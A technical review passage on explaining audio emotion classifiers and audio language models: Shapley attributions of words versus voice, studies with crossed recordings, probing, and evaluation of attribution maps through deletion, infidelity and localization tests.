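Happy words raise the probability by 0.7 in the neutral voice and by 0.6 in the happy one, an average of 0.65. The happy voice raises it by 0.2 with neutral words and by 0.1 with happy ones, an average of 0.15. These averages are the Shapley values for two players, words and voice, and they add up to the full difference of 0.8. Dividing the 0.8 this way requires the recordings in which words and voice disagree, because ordinary happy and neutral speech give only the two endpoints, 0.9 and 0.1.

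The voice adds less when the words are already happy, so the two cues partly overlap. Some of that overlap comes from the scale, because a probability of 0.8 has little room to rise. On the log-odds scale, log[p/(1 − p)], the words contribute 3.3 and the voice 1.1, so the words' share of the total is 75%, compared with 81% on the probability scale. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives such a share needs to name the scale.

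The result also depends on what "neutral" means. Replacing happy words with sad ones rather than neutral ones would measure a different contrast and probably increase the measured effect of the words. Synthetic neutral speech may differ from the original in naturalness as well as emotion, which would make the voice seem more important than it is.

The same design can split the score of a single word into a part for meaning and a part for tone. For "hate", it would need four versions, each inserted into the same sentence: the original, the same word in a calm voice, a harmless word in the furious voice, and a harmless word in a calm voice. The two parts add up to the difference in score between the first and last versions. Inserting a word creates edges, as masking does, so it makes sense to cut and rejoin the original version too. This takes much more work than silencing a word, so it is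 worthwhile mainly for the few segments with the highest scores.

### Emotion models that receive only sound

An emotion classifier without a transcript can still use the words, because they are in the audio. In 2022, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues tested this by having a speech synthesiser read positive and negative sentences in a neutral voice. They gave the recordings to a fine-tuned speech model that predicts valence (how positive the emotion is), arousal (how active) and dominance (how much in control the speaker is). The valence predictions followed the sentiment of the text, including negations, while the arousal and dominance predictions did not. This test corresponds to the column of the table above in which the voice stays constant and the words change.

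Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens (2026), in *The Correlation Between Emotion in Text and Speech Segments is Limited*, found a similar division with a different method. They had eight language models rate the emotion in transcripts and compared the ratings with the predictions of models that receive only audio. On podcasts, the highest correlations were 0.63 for valence, 0.38 for arousal and 0.12 for dominance. Valence correlations were also the highest on audiobooks and TED talks.

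This fits the idea that speech models infer valence from the words, but it is weaker evidence than the synthesiser test. People tend to sound pleased when they say pleasant things, so a model that used only the voice would also partly agree with the transcript. Podcast ratings from people who heard both the words and the voice showed the same pattern as the speech models.

A speech-only emotion classifier takes only audio as input, but it can still use the words as well as how they are spoken. How much it relies on the words depends on its training data. In the Emotional Speech Database, speakers record the same sentences in every emotion, so the words do not predict the label and a classifier trained on it has no reason to use them. Podcast speakers do not repeat the same sentences in every emotion, so their words can help predict the label.

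### Audio language models given crossed recordings

Corrêa and colleagues applied the full crossed design to audio language models. They had GPT-4.5 write 104 sentences that were angry, happy, sad or neutral. Half of the emotional ones name the emotion, as in "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", and the others only imply it. Three speech synthesisers then produced each sentence in four emotional voices, giving 1,248 recordings. The researchers instructed the models to judge by tone of voice only and to ignore the meaning of the words.

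The table shows how often the answers matched the emotion of the voice and of the words. The ranges cover the three synthesisers.

| Model | Named emotion: voice | Named emotion: words | Implied emotion: voice | Implied emotion: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 26% | 96–97% | 25–30% | 89–92% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25–29% | 94–100% | 30–38% | 66–83% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 26% | 97–99% | 29–30% | 69–76% |
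| SALMONN | 27–29% | 80–90% | 26–33% | 21–30% |
| Speech-only classifier | 48–53% | 27–31% | 46–53% | 31–33% |

Because each sentence occurs equally often in all four voices, a model that always follows the words will match the voice 25% of the time. Most of the audio language models come close to 25% when the sentence names the emotion. SALMONN differs when the emotion is only implied, following neither the words nor the voice well. It may depend on the sentence containing an emotion word.

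Corrêa and colleagues summarise the answers of all four models with Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1:

V = √( χ² / [n(k − 1)] )

Here n is the number of answers, k is the number of emotions, and χ² measures how far the answers are from what we would expect if the two variables were independent. V was 0.65 between answers and words, and 0.08 between answers and voice. The effect of the voice was statistically significant, but with 4,978 answers even a very small effect is significant.

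Human listeners identified the intended emotion in 39% to 62% of the synthetic recordings, depending on the synthesiser, compared with 71% of real ones. The speech-only classifier was still right about half the time, so the recordings contained evidence of the emotion that the audio language models largely failed to use.

The classifier, trained on the Emotional Speech Database, also shows no sign of following the words. Its answers matched the emotion of the words in 27% to 33% of the emotional sentences. If it ignored the words and answered "neutral" 9% of the time, it would match them by chance in (1 − 0.09)/3, or about 30%, of cases. This chance rate is above 25% because the sentences are all angry, happy or sad, and the classifier rarely answers "neutral".

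### Evidence in the model that does not reach the answer

A model might miss the emotion in a voice because its encoder discards it, or because later stages fail to use it. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage where the information is lost. Their dataset, CREMA-ASIS, has 77,559 synthetic recordings that combine sentences from Reddit with the voices of 91 actors. The models had to identify the emotion of the voice and the sentiment of the words separately.

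The four models rarely reported a mismatch between voice and words. When the voice was angry and the words were negative, they labeled both correctly in 51% to 88% of cases. When the voice was angry and the words were positive, they did so in 0% to 44%, and none ever correctly reported a disgusted voice with positive words. When the voice was emotional and the words were neutral, they usually labeled both as neutral.

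Chen and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's internal vectors. A probe on the audio encoder's output identified the emotion of the voice about 75% of the time. By the last layer, accuracy had fallen to 67% in Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 and to 59% in Qwen2-Audio, while accuracy for the sentiment of the words had risen above 85%. The models' own answers about the voice were right only 36% to 43% of the time. Much of the information about vocal emotion is therefore still present in the last layer but not reflected in the models' answers.

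Fine-tuning on crossed recordings improved those answers considerably, but much less of the gain appeared on other recordings:

| Model | CREMA-ASIS, before and after | Other recordings, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 36% → 78% | 52% → 57% |
| Kimi-Audio | 42% → 75% | 52% → 48% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 43% → 75% | 61% → 62% |

After fine-tuning, the models also scored above the 65% that three human listeners reached by majority vote on a sample of the synthetic recordings. The models may have learned patterns specific to the synthesiser or to particular acting styles, along with more general signs of emotion. Fine-tuning can teach a model to use the voice, but a high score on synthetic recordings does not show that it will do so in ordinary speech.

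A probe shows what information a model's internal values contain, and changing those values can show what the model uses. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, switched off neurons they had selected for one emotion, which harmed recognition of that emotion much more than of the others. Neurons selected for anger, for example, could respond to angry words, angry voices or both. Repeating the experiment on crossed recordings, in which the words and voice can express different emotions, would help to distinguish these cases.

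### The LISTEN benchmark

Chen and colleagues' LISTEN benchmark uses existing recordings instead of synthetic speech. Its 7,939 multiple-choice questions fall into four groups. The first has neutral words and includes sentences read with emotion. In the second, the words agree with the voice. The third consists of sarcastic lines from television, where the words conflict with the voice. The fourth contains sounds without words, such as laughter and sighs.

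Five of the six models accept audio, and the other accepts only transcripts. The table shows the percent accuracy of those five, first with audio alone and then with audio and a written transcript.

| Model | Neutral words | Conflicting words | No words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 34.0 / 19.8 | 38.5 / 39.1 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 29.3 / 25.3 | 37.4 / 39.1 | 21.0 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 / 15.2 | 36.0 / 36.0 | 22.7 |
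| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 / 24.6 | 35.8 / 38.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 / 41.7 | 36.9 / 42.6 | 15.7 |
| Always the most common label | 16.9 | 39.0 | 32.6 |

For conflicting words, always guessing the most common label (last row) would match or beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with a transcript, so the higher accuracies there than for neutral words don't mean the models did better. For sounds without words, the same guess would beat every model.

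Chen and colleagues also calculate a baseline for each model from how often it gives each label. If a model gives label i with frequency pᵢ and label i is the correct answer with frequency qᵢ, random answers with the same frequencies would be right in Σ pᵢqᵢ of cases. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on conflicting words with a transcript, this baseline is 23.3%, well below the model's accuracy of 42.6%. The model therefore gets some information from the input, even though it barely beats a fixed guess.

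Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on the words than on how they are spoken. The most direct support comes from the neutral sentences, where adding a neutral transcript to the same audio lowered the accuracy of four of the five models, including a 14-point drop for Qwen2.5-Omni. The transcript contained no words that weren't already in the audio, so it seems to have pulled the answers toward "neutral". However, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, and the wording of the question also changed with the type of input.

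The results for the other groups suggest more generally that these models are poor at recognising emotion from any source. The models did badly even on laughter and sighs, which have no words to dominate the voice. When words and voice agreed, accuracy was only 31% to 39% from the transcript and 31% to 42% from the audio. The groups also come from different collections, so comparing sarcasm with neutral sentences also means comparing television with acted readings. The crossed recordings of Corrêa and colleagues are better evidence that words override the voice. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

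### Mismatches in ordinary speech

Deliberately mismatched recordings could exaggerate a problem that is rare in practice. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, therefore measured how far words and voice disagree in three existing collections: acted sentences, dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and opinions from online videos. They gave the words and the audio of each utterance separate ratings for valence, arousal and dominance. The distance between the two sets of ratings,

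d = √[ (V₁ − V₂)² + (A₁ − A₂)² + (D₁ − D₂)² ]

gives the size of the disagreement, which they converted into a probability of mismatch. These probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human judgements.

When the same model handled both text and audio, a higher probability of mismatch raised the odds of an error whenever the input included audio. This held in all three collections, after accounting for the correct emotion. Without audio, the results were inconsistent. In one collection the effect reversed when a different model read the same transcripts, so a study that uses one model for text and another for audio can easily mistake a difference between models for an effect of the voice.

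Simple classifiers trained on the same ratings did not have this problem, and if anything, mismatches helped them. Some emotions often come with words that do not fit the voice, and a trained classifier can learn to use this as a cue. Jing and Laban take the contrast as a sign that audio language models combine words and voice badly. But the contrast may also come from training, since the classifiers were trained on the task and the audio language models were only prompted.

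The analysis shows that disagreement makes errors more likely, but not which source the model followed. It may also underestimate disagreement, because the ratings of the voice come from a wav2vec 2.0 model that receives the full recording. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that a model of this kind takes valence partly from the words. If this one does too, the distance compares the words with a mixture of words and voice.

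### Telling the model how the voice sounds

A written description of the voice might help a model that fails to use the voice itself. In *Why Tell an Audio Language Model What It Can Already Hear?*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2026) added six short descriptions to the prompt, covering energy, pitch, brightness, rate of change, formants and voice quality. Standard software measured these properties in the recording, and most of the descriptions were levels on a five-step scale, such as "very low" to "very high". The model still received the full audio.

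They scored the answers by averaging the accuracy for each emotion, so that common emotions did not count more than rare ones. These are the results for Audio Flamingo 3 on 5,531 IEMOCAP utterances with four emotions:

| Descriptions in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.754 |
| Correct | 0.776 |
| From a different recording | 0.760 |
| Reversed, with "very low" for "very high" | 0.758 |
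| Random | 0.759 |

Correct descriptions raised accuracy by 0.022. Descriptions of a different recording raised it by 0.006, so about a quarter of the gain came from having any descriptions, and the remaining 0.016 depended on their content. Replacing more of the descriptions with random ones gradually removed the benefit. On German children's speech, the same model improved from 0.253 to 0.269, but guessing among the five labels would give 0.2.

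Tsangko and colleagues infer that the model does not fully use acoustic information already present in its input. Another possible explanation is that the levels added information that the recording did not contain. The software assigned each level by comparing the recording with the rest of the dataset, and for pitch and formants in IEMOCAP, with speakers of the same gender. "Very low" energy therefore means quiet for this dataset, which cannot be determined from one recording. Levels based on fixed thresholds would provide a fairer test because they could be worked out from the recording alone.

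Accuracy with reversed descriptions was no lower than with no descriptions, so the model does not simply follow the prompt's description of the voice. This is consistent with the finding that it follows spoken words, because "low energy" is a much weaker hint of sadness than "I'm so sad", and the experiment never changed the words in the recording. It therefore does not show how much of the original 0.754 came from those words.

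### Shares of audio and text

Shapley values can also produce a single figure for how much a model uses audio. Morais and Fuentes calculate a score φ for every audio segment and every token of the written question, then compare the sizes of the scores:

audio share = Σ |φ| over audio / ( Σ |φ| over audio + Σ |φ| over text )

The audio shares do not show which model uses the audio better. On the music questions, Qwen-Audio had less than half the audio share of MU-LLaMA, but it answered 44–47% of them correctly, compared with 30–32% for MU-LLaMA. Within each model, the audio share was similar for correct and incorrect answers.

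A model with a low audio share can still use the sound precisely. When Qwen-Audio answered that a recording contained a bell, the positive scores for the word "bell" often fell where the bell rang, even though the audio scores were small overall. MU-LLaMA's scores were spread across the recording. The audio share also varies with the task. When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe a recording instead of choosing an answer, its share more than tripled, to 73%.

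Part of the difficulty comes from ignoring the signs of the scores. Suppose two audio segments score +0.4 and −0.4, and only one question token matters, with a score of +0.2. The audio share is 0.8/1.0, or 80%, although the audio has no net effect on the answer. Random error in the scores has a similar effect, because errors above and below zero both add to the sum of absolute values.

*Dr. SHAP-AV* uses the same kind of share to compare sound with video of the lips. Audio's share was still 38–46% when the background noise was ten times as powerful as the speech. The share measures all influence on the output, including that of noise that misleads the recogniser.

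For emotion recognition, the main limitation of the audio share is that it counts spoken words as audio. A model that uses only the words it hears, and not the voice, could therefore have an audio share close to 100%. The crossed design measures words and voice separately because it defines them as the players.

### Measuring the sound in highlighted regions

Even when a highlighted stretch reflects the voice, the map does not show which qualities of the voice affected the prediction. In *Beyond Saliency*, Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025) try to identify these qualities by measuring the sound at the highlighted times. They trained a classifier on spectrograms from CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak the same 12 sentences in six emotions. Because the wording gives little indication of the emotion, a map for this classifier mostly reflects how the sentences were spoken.

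They made one set of attribution maps by masking and another with a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each recording, they took the five 0.15-second windows with the highest total score. They measured loudness, pitch, breathiness and other properties in those windows, and compared the averages with what research on emotional speech predicts, for example that anger is loud and high-pitched and sadness is quiet and low-pitched.

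With the relevance maps, the average loudness in the highlighted windows was 2.03 for angry recordings and 0.19 for sad ones. Nasr and colleagues count this as support for the maps. But angry speech is louder throughout, so almost any windows would show a difference. Their comparison with the full recordings makes it possible to estimate how much the maps add:

| Average in relevance maps | Highlighted windows | Difference from full recording |
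|---|---|---|
| Anger, loudness | 2.03 | +0.43 |
| Sadness, loudness | 0.19 | +0.03 |
| Anger, pitch in semitones | 22.99 | −2.55 |
| Sadness, pitch in semitones | 3.80 | −0.69 |

If both columns cover the same recordings, the average loudness of the full recordings is 1.60 for anger and 0.16 for sadness. Nearly four-fifths of the loudness gap would then be present without any attribution map. The highlighted parts of angry speech are louder than the rest, as expected, but lower in pitch, contrary to the prediction.

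The pitch values are doubtful. They are in semitones above 27.5 Hz, so 3.80 corresponds to about 34 Hz, far below a normal speaking voice. Windows without a measurable pitch, such as those on a voiceless consonant, were probably counted as zero in the average. If so, the average partly reflects how much of each window contained a voiced sound.

Nasr and colleagues also found that the cues matched the predictions less well when the classifier was wrong. This could help people spot suspicious predictions, but it doesn't test the maps, because an angry recording that sounds unusually calm is harder to classify and has less typical loudness whatever the map highlights.

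The measurements describe the sound at a given time, but the classifier may have used a different property of it. A direct test would change a single property, and only within the highlighted window. If lowering the loudness there reduces the predicted probability of anger, and lowering it by the same amount in other windows does not, loudness at that moment probably mattered. This test would combine the local detail of a map with the selective changes that Pastor and colleagues make to whole recordings.

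### Recordings with marked emotion times

To check whether an attribution map places an emotion at the right time, researchers need recordings in which someone has marked when the emotion occurs. Most emotion datasets have only one label per utterance. *Speech Emotion Diarization* (Wang, Ravanelli and Yacoubi, 2023) introduced an exception, the Zaion Emotion Dataset, which has 180 utterances from 73 speakers, 17 minutes in total. The recordings come from online videos such as interviews, comedy shows and sports commentary, and each contains a single stretch of happy, sad or angry speech.

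Three people first selected emotional utterances. Five annotators with linguistic training then divided these into parts, labelled each part and marked the exact start and end of the emotion. Their agreement over slices of 10 milliseconds gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This agreement is high, but most slices lie well inside or outside an emotional stretch, where annotators agree easily. It does not mean they placed the boundaries within 10 milliseconds of each other.

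One could check a map against the dataset by comparing the share of its positive score that falls within the marked stretch with the share of the recording that the stretch covers. If the emotion fills 40% of a recording, a map with 40% of its positive score there does no better than one that scores every frame equally. The same calculation for a map of loudness would show whether the attribution does better than simply finding the loud parts.

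A poor match could mean either that the map is wrong or that the classifier used a sound the annotators did not consider emotional. The annotators also heard words and voice together, so their boundaries cannot separate the two. Wang and colleagues excluded utterances with silences longer than 0.2 seconds, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a map handles long pauses correctly.

Locating emotion is difficult even for models trained to do it. Wang and colleagues measured the share of each recording's duration that a model labeled incorrectly, including missed emotions and false alarms. Their best model was wrong for 30% of the time. It was trained on 21 hours of artificial recordings, made by joining neutral and emotional utterances from the same speaker. Such recordings are easy to produce in large numbers and have exactly known boundaries, but their labels are correct only if each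 emotional utterance is emotional from beginning to end, and a classifier may react to the join itself.

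## Testing whether the scores point to the right place

There are two main ways to test an attribution map. One is to remove the audio with the highest scores and measure how much the model's output changes. This works on any recording, but the result depends on how the tester removes the audio. The other is to compare the map with the known location of the evidence, such as the time of a particular word. This gives a more definite answer, but recordings where the location is known are hard to find, especially for emotion.

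### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion tests for images. On audio, deletion removes segments from highest attribution score to lowest. If the attribution map is good, the target score should fall quickly, so the area under its curve is small. Insertion starts from an empty recording and restores the segments in the same order, so the target score should rise quickly and the area should be large.

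The earlier example split a two-second recording into five segments. A classifier gave "angry" a probability of 0.80, and masking one segment at a time ranked the segments 2, 4, 1, 3, 5. The table compares deleting the segments in that order with deleting them from left to right. Values that the earlier example didn't give are invented.

| Segments removed | Highest score first | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
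| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each step removes a fifth of the recording. Joining the points with straight lines gives the map's order an area of

0.2 × (0.80/2 + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.10/2) = 0.27

and the left-to-right order an area of 0.43. The 0.27 means little without such a comparison, because the area also depends on how confident the model was to begin with. For insertion, suppose the probabilities are 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.80. The area is then 0.65. The curve falls at the end because segment 5 counts against anger.

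With a recogniser, testers often plot word error rate instead, which is why a higher deletion score was better for SPES. Both tests use only how the segments rank by score, so a map that gives five segments scores of 0.35, 0.14, 0.02, 0 and −0.06 gets the same result as one that gives them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion rewards maps with sharp peaks, while insertion rewards maps that spread their scores and so restore more secondary evidence early. It prefers deletion because the first steps stay close to the real input, whereas insertion starts far from it. Petsiuk and colleagues used different fillings for the two tests. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can infer a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because adding regions to a plain one creates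 sharp edges. Ranjan and colleagues treat their insertion and deletion curves for LEAF-X as proxy evidence rather than proof.

### Infidelity

Infidelity, a measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also tests the size of the scores. It treats the map as a prediction of how far the output will fall under a given change to the input:

INFD = E[ ( IᵀΦ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

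Here x is the input, I is what the test subtracts from it, and Φ holds the map's scores per unit of input, so IᵀΦ is the predicted fall in the output f. E is the average over many random choices of I, and a lower average is better.

When the test replaces whole segments with a baseline, the predicted fall in probability is the sum of their scores. In the five-segment example, segments 2 and 4 score 0.35 and 0.14, so masking both should lower the probability by 0.49. It falls from 0.80 to 0.20, a drop of 0.60. The squared error for this mask is (0.49 − 0.60)², or about 0.012.

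### The test's masks can decide the winner

Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods each achieve the lowest possible infidelity for a particular choice of the perturbation I. One-at-a-time masking is optimal when the test masks one part at a time, and Shapley values are optimal when it draws masks with KernelSHAP's weighting. As the perturbations become tiny, the optimal map approaches the plain gradient.

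In the two-shout example from the masking section, either shout alone is enough for an output of 1. Masking one shout at a time therefore scores both 0, while Shapley values give each shout one half.

| Masks used in the test | Infidelity of scores 0 and 0 | Infidelity of scores ½ and ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Each shout alone | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both shouts together | 1 | 0 |

Each map gets a perfect score on one test and a clearly worse score on the other, although the model and the recording are the same. Comparing methods with only one of these tests would mostly measure which method used masks similar to the test's.

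Deletion has the same problem. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the two tests, computes its scores by dimming random parts of the image to zero. It matched or beat the methods they compared it with, including some that use the model's internals. Better maps may explain this result, but masking tests also favor masking methods. Someone comparing methods on speech can reduce this advantage by testing with a filling that none of them used, such as noise if they all used silence.

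Even with the masks and filling fixed, the choice of measure matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. As in the tests by Pastor and colleagues, comprehensiveness is the drop in the output after removing the highlighted parts, and sufficiency is the drop when only those parts remain.

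Suppose a recording contains two shouts and a sigh. The shouts add 0.8 to the probability of anger whether one or both are present, and the sigh adds 0.1, so the full recording gets 0.9. One explanation highlights only the first shout, and another highlights only the sigh.

| Highlighted part | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First shout | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.0 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
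| Sigh | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The sigh does better on comprehensiveness, because the second shout makes up for the loss of the first, but the shout does much better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such measures test different claims, so neither result has to be a mistake, and that the choice between them should depend on how the explanation will be used. A tester should remove a sound to find out whether the classifier needed it, and keep only that sound to find out whether it would have been enough.

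### When masked audio breaks the model

Masking artefacts can make a deletion curve fall and can also distort the attribution scores. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the opposite error in images, where an oval patch on a plain background can make a classifier predict "balloon".

Silencing the same amount of speech can do very different damage depending on how the gaps are spread. Deleting the audio at a map's ten highest scores leaves one long gap if they all fall in a single second. If they are scattered, it leaves ten short gaps with up to twenty edges, which may disturb ten words. A noisy map can therefore do well on a deletion test just because its high scores are scattered. A fair control removes the same number of gaps, with the same lengths, from random places.

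Another control is to check whether deleting the audio highlighted for one sound also affects the model's predictions for other sounds. *What Did the MLLM Hear?* reports such a check for STAG, a method that explains the captions audio language models write for sounds. For each of 1,025 sound events mentioned in captions, the researchers deleted the region STAG had highlighted and measured the change in the log-probability of the words for that event and for the other events in the caption. The average change was −0.925 for the target and −0.562 for the others, so the probability typically fell to 40% of its original value for the target and to 57% for the others.

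The deletions affected the target event more than other events, which supports the maps. But about three-fifths of the average effect also appeared in events that STAG had not been asked about. Some of this is legitimate because sounds overlap, and some may be general damage, since the deletions removed on average 26% of the time-frequency plane and 37% of the energy. The target event disappeared from 59.5% of newly written captions. This figure would be easier to judge alongside the result of deleting random regions of the same size.

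### Phonemes with known positions

When the location of a sound is already known, the scores can be checked against it without removing any audio. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan used the phoneme times that linguists had marked in TIMIT. They took one sentence read by all 630 speakers and explained each phoneme in the output of a Kaldi recogniser. They then checked whether the audio segment containing that phoneme ranked first, in the top three or in the top five.

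The experiment compared three variants of LIME. In each, a masked recording scores 1 if the recognizer still outputs the phoneme and 0 if it doesn't. Basic LIME masks TIMIT's hand-marked segments anywhere in the sentence. LIME-WS masks the same segments, but confines each set of masks to a short sliding window. LIME-TS also uses the window, but cuts the audio into equal 70-millisecond slices.

| Method | Ranked first | In top three | In top five |
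|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| LIME-WS | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| LIME-TS | 86% | 96% | 97% |

A random ranking put the right segment first in at most 3% of cases, so all three methods did better than chance. The first two rows can be compared most directly because they use the same segments and the same rule for success. The difference between them suggests that keeping the masks close together helps, perhaps because it does less damage to the rest of the sentence.

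The test used an easier rule for LIME-TS. LIME-TS slices do not line up with the phonemes, so a phoneme can overlap more than one slice, and the test counted a success if any of those slices ranked high enough. The 2023 paper reports that nearly 40% of phonemes overlap several slices. Wu (2025), in *Robustness and Explainability in Automatic Speech Recognition and Speaker Verification*, writes that phonemes always overlap several slices, usually two. A phoneme of average length, 78 milliseconds, cannot fit inside one 70-millisecond slice, so the 40% figure seems doubtful.

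The easier rule hardly helps a random ranking, but it does help a map that is slightly misaligned in time. A slice that covers the last 10 milliseconds of a phoneme and the first 60 of the next one still counts as correct. It is unknown how much of the 37-point lead over LIME-WS comes from this. Accepting only the slice with the largest overlap would make the comparison fairer.

Basic LIME scored 40%, but it may also have been right about the model in some of the other 60% of cases. The test places a phoneme where a linguist hears it, and the recogniser may have relied on something else. In one of Wu's examples, masking an *s* made the recogniser write the neighbouring *d* as *dh*. A map that gave the *s* a high score for that *d* would be right about the model, but the test would count it as wrong if the *s* ranked first.

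The results for women have the same ambiguity. Basic LIME ranked the right segment first in 35% of cases for women and 42% for men. Wu, Bell and Rajan suggest that the recogniser handles male speech better because 70% of the speakers in TIMIT are men. If it does handle male speech better, the evidence it uses for women's phonemes may be less concentrated in the expected place, and the lower score would be partly due to the recogniser.

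### Keywords, sound events and drums

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this ambiguity by choosing tasks in which the evidence is unlikely to lie outside known times. The first is to detect the word "little" in audiobooks, with word times from the Montreal Forced Aligner. The second is to detect speech, music or dog sounds in recordings where people have marked when these occur. The third is to count the kick drums in a synthetic sequence of ten drum hits.

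They cut each recording into 100-millisecond segments and made about 3,000 masked versions. Each version replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of the audio with silence or random noise, in blocks of one, three or five segments. They then trained a simple surrogate model to predict the log-odds of the class from the list of masked segments, and took each segment's importance from the surrogate.

They compared three surrogates: linear regression, a version of KernelSHAP and a random forest. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which checks whether particular segments are audible, one at a time. For the two shouts, a tree could learn to check the first and output 1 if it is audible, and otherwise to check the second and output 1 if it is audible or 0 if it isn't. A weighted sum cannot reproduce this rule exactly. The forest's importances measure how much the checks on each segment improve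 the prediction. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a segment supported the class or counted against it.

To score a map, Bolaños and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen segment inside the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen segment outside it. A perfect map scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Take a one-second recording with the event in segments 4 to 6:

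| Segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the event? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

There are 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one segment inside and one outside. Segments 4 and 5 each score higher than all seven outside segments. Segment 6 scores higher than five of them but lower than segments 3 and 7. The AUC is therefore (7 + 7 + 5)/21 = 0.90.

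If the event is a drum hit, segment 6 may contain only its fading end, and the model may not have used it. Leaving that segment out raises the AUC to 14/14, or 1. When Bolaños and colleagues did this with their real drum data, keeping only the first 0.25 seconds of each kick, the best method's AUC rose to almost 1 and the order of the six combinations of surrogate and filling stayed the same. Marked regions that are somewhat too long may therefore lower every method's score without changing which one is best, though the evidence for this comes only from drums.

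The random forest did best on every task. Noise was the better filling for drums, and silence was better for the three kinds of sound events, which all involved the same classifier. For the keyword, every combination had an AUC close to 1, so a nearly perfect match is possible, but the keyword task is no use for choosing between methods. The samples were small, with 44 to 71 recordings per task, and included only confident or correct detections. Maps of wrong answers, which people often want to explain, may be less accurate.

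Every sequence in the drum task has exactly ten hits, so a model could work out the number of kicks by counting the other drums. A map that highlighted those drums would then be faithful to the model but still get a low AUC.

### The two kinds of test disagree

Bolaños and colleagues also measured faithfulness without using the known locations. They masked the highest-scored 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of segments and calculated

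faithfulness = s(full recording) − s(recording without the top-scored segments)

where s is the log-odds of the original class. On the drum task, this measure ranked SHAP as the best method, while the AUC ranked it as the worst. Someone without the drum times would have chosen the map that was worst at finding the drums.

The best-scoring method also depended on how much audio the test removed. SHAP with noise came first when the test removed the top 1% or 10%, and linear regression with silence came first at 5%. The random forest with noise, which ranked first by AUC, came first only at 20%. Removing exactly as much audio as the kicks occupied brought the two rankings closer on the drum task, but not on the sound events.

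Counting may explain part of the conflict. If a recording has three kicks, removing one changes the correct answer from three to two, so removing the only kick a map finds can cause a large drop. The AUC is high only if the map ranks all three kicks above the other drums. The two measures then test different things, as in the example with the sigh, and the AUC is the better guide for finding every place the model used.

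The scores Bolaños and colleagues tested may be far from true Shapley values, so the result doesn't show that Shapley values are generally poor at finding sounds. They dropped KernelSHAP's requirement that the equation match the model's output for a fully masked recording, because that requirement made their results worse. Their masks also covered only 20% to 40% of each recording, while KernelSHAP gives most weight to versions with almost everything or almost nothing masked.

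### Overlap depends on where the map is cut off

Many location tests apply a threshold to turn the map into a yes-or-no mask. They then measure intersection over union (IoU), which is the time the mask and the event share divided by the total time that either one covers. *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier* (Dumpis and Virtanen, 2026) did this for ten-second mixtures of household sounds, using a classifier that had learned only which sounds were present, not when they occurred. "Peak inside event" is the share of cases in which the map's highest point falls within the event.

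| Map | IoU | Peak inside event |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 82.6% |
| Random scores | 0.19 | 28.3% |
| Loudness | 0.16 | 15.9% |

The last row, loudness, is a control that few speech studies include. It did no better than chance, so integrated gradients cannot have succeeded just by marking the loud parts. However, a clip can contain several sounds, and the loudest is often not the one being explained. A loudness map would do better on a recording of a single speaker.

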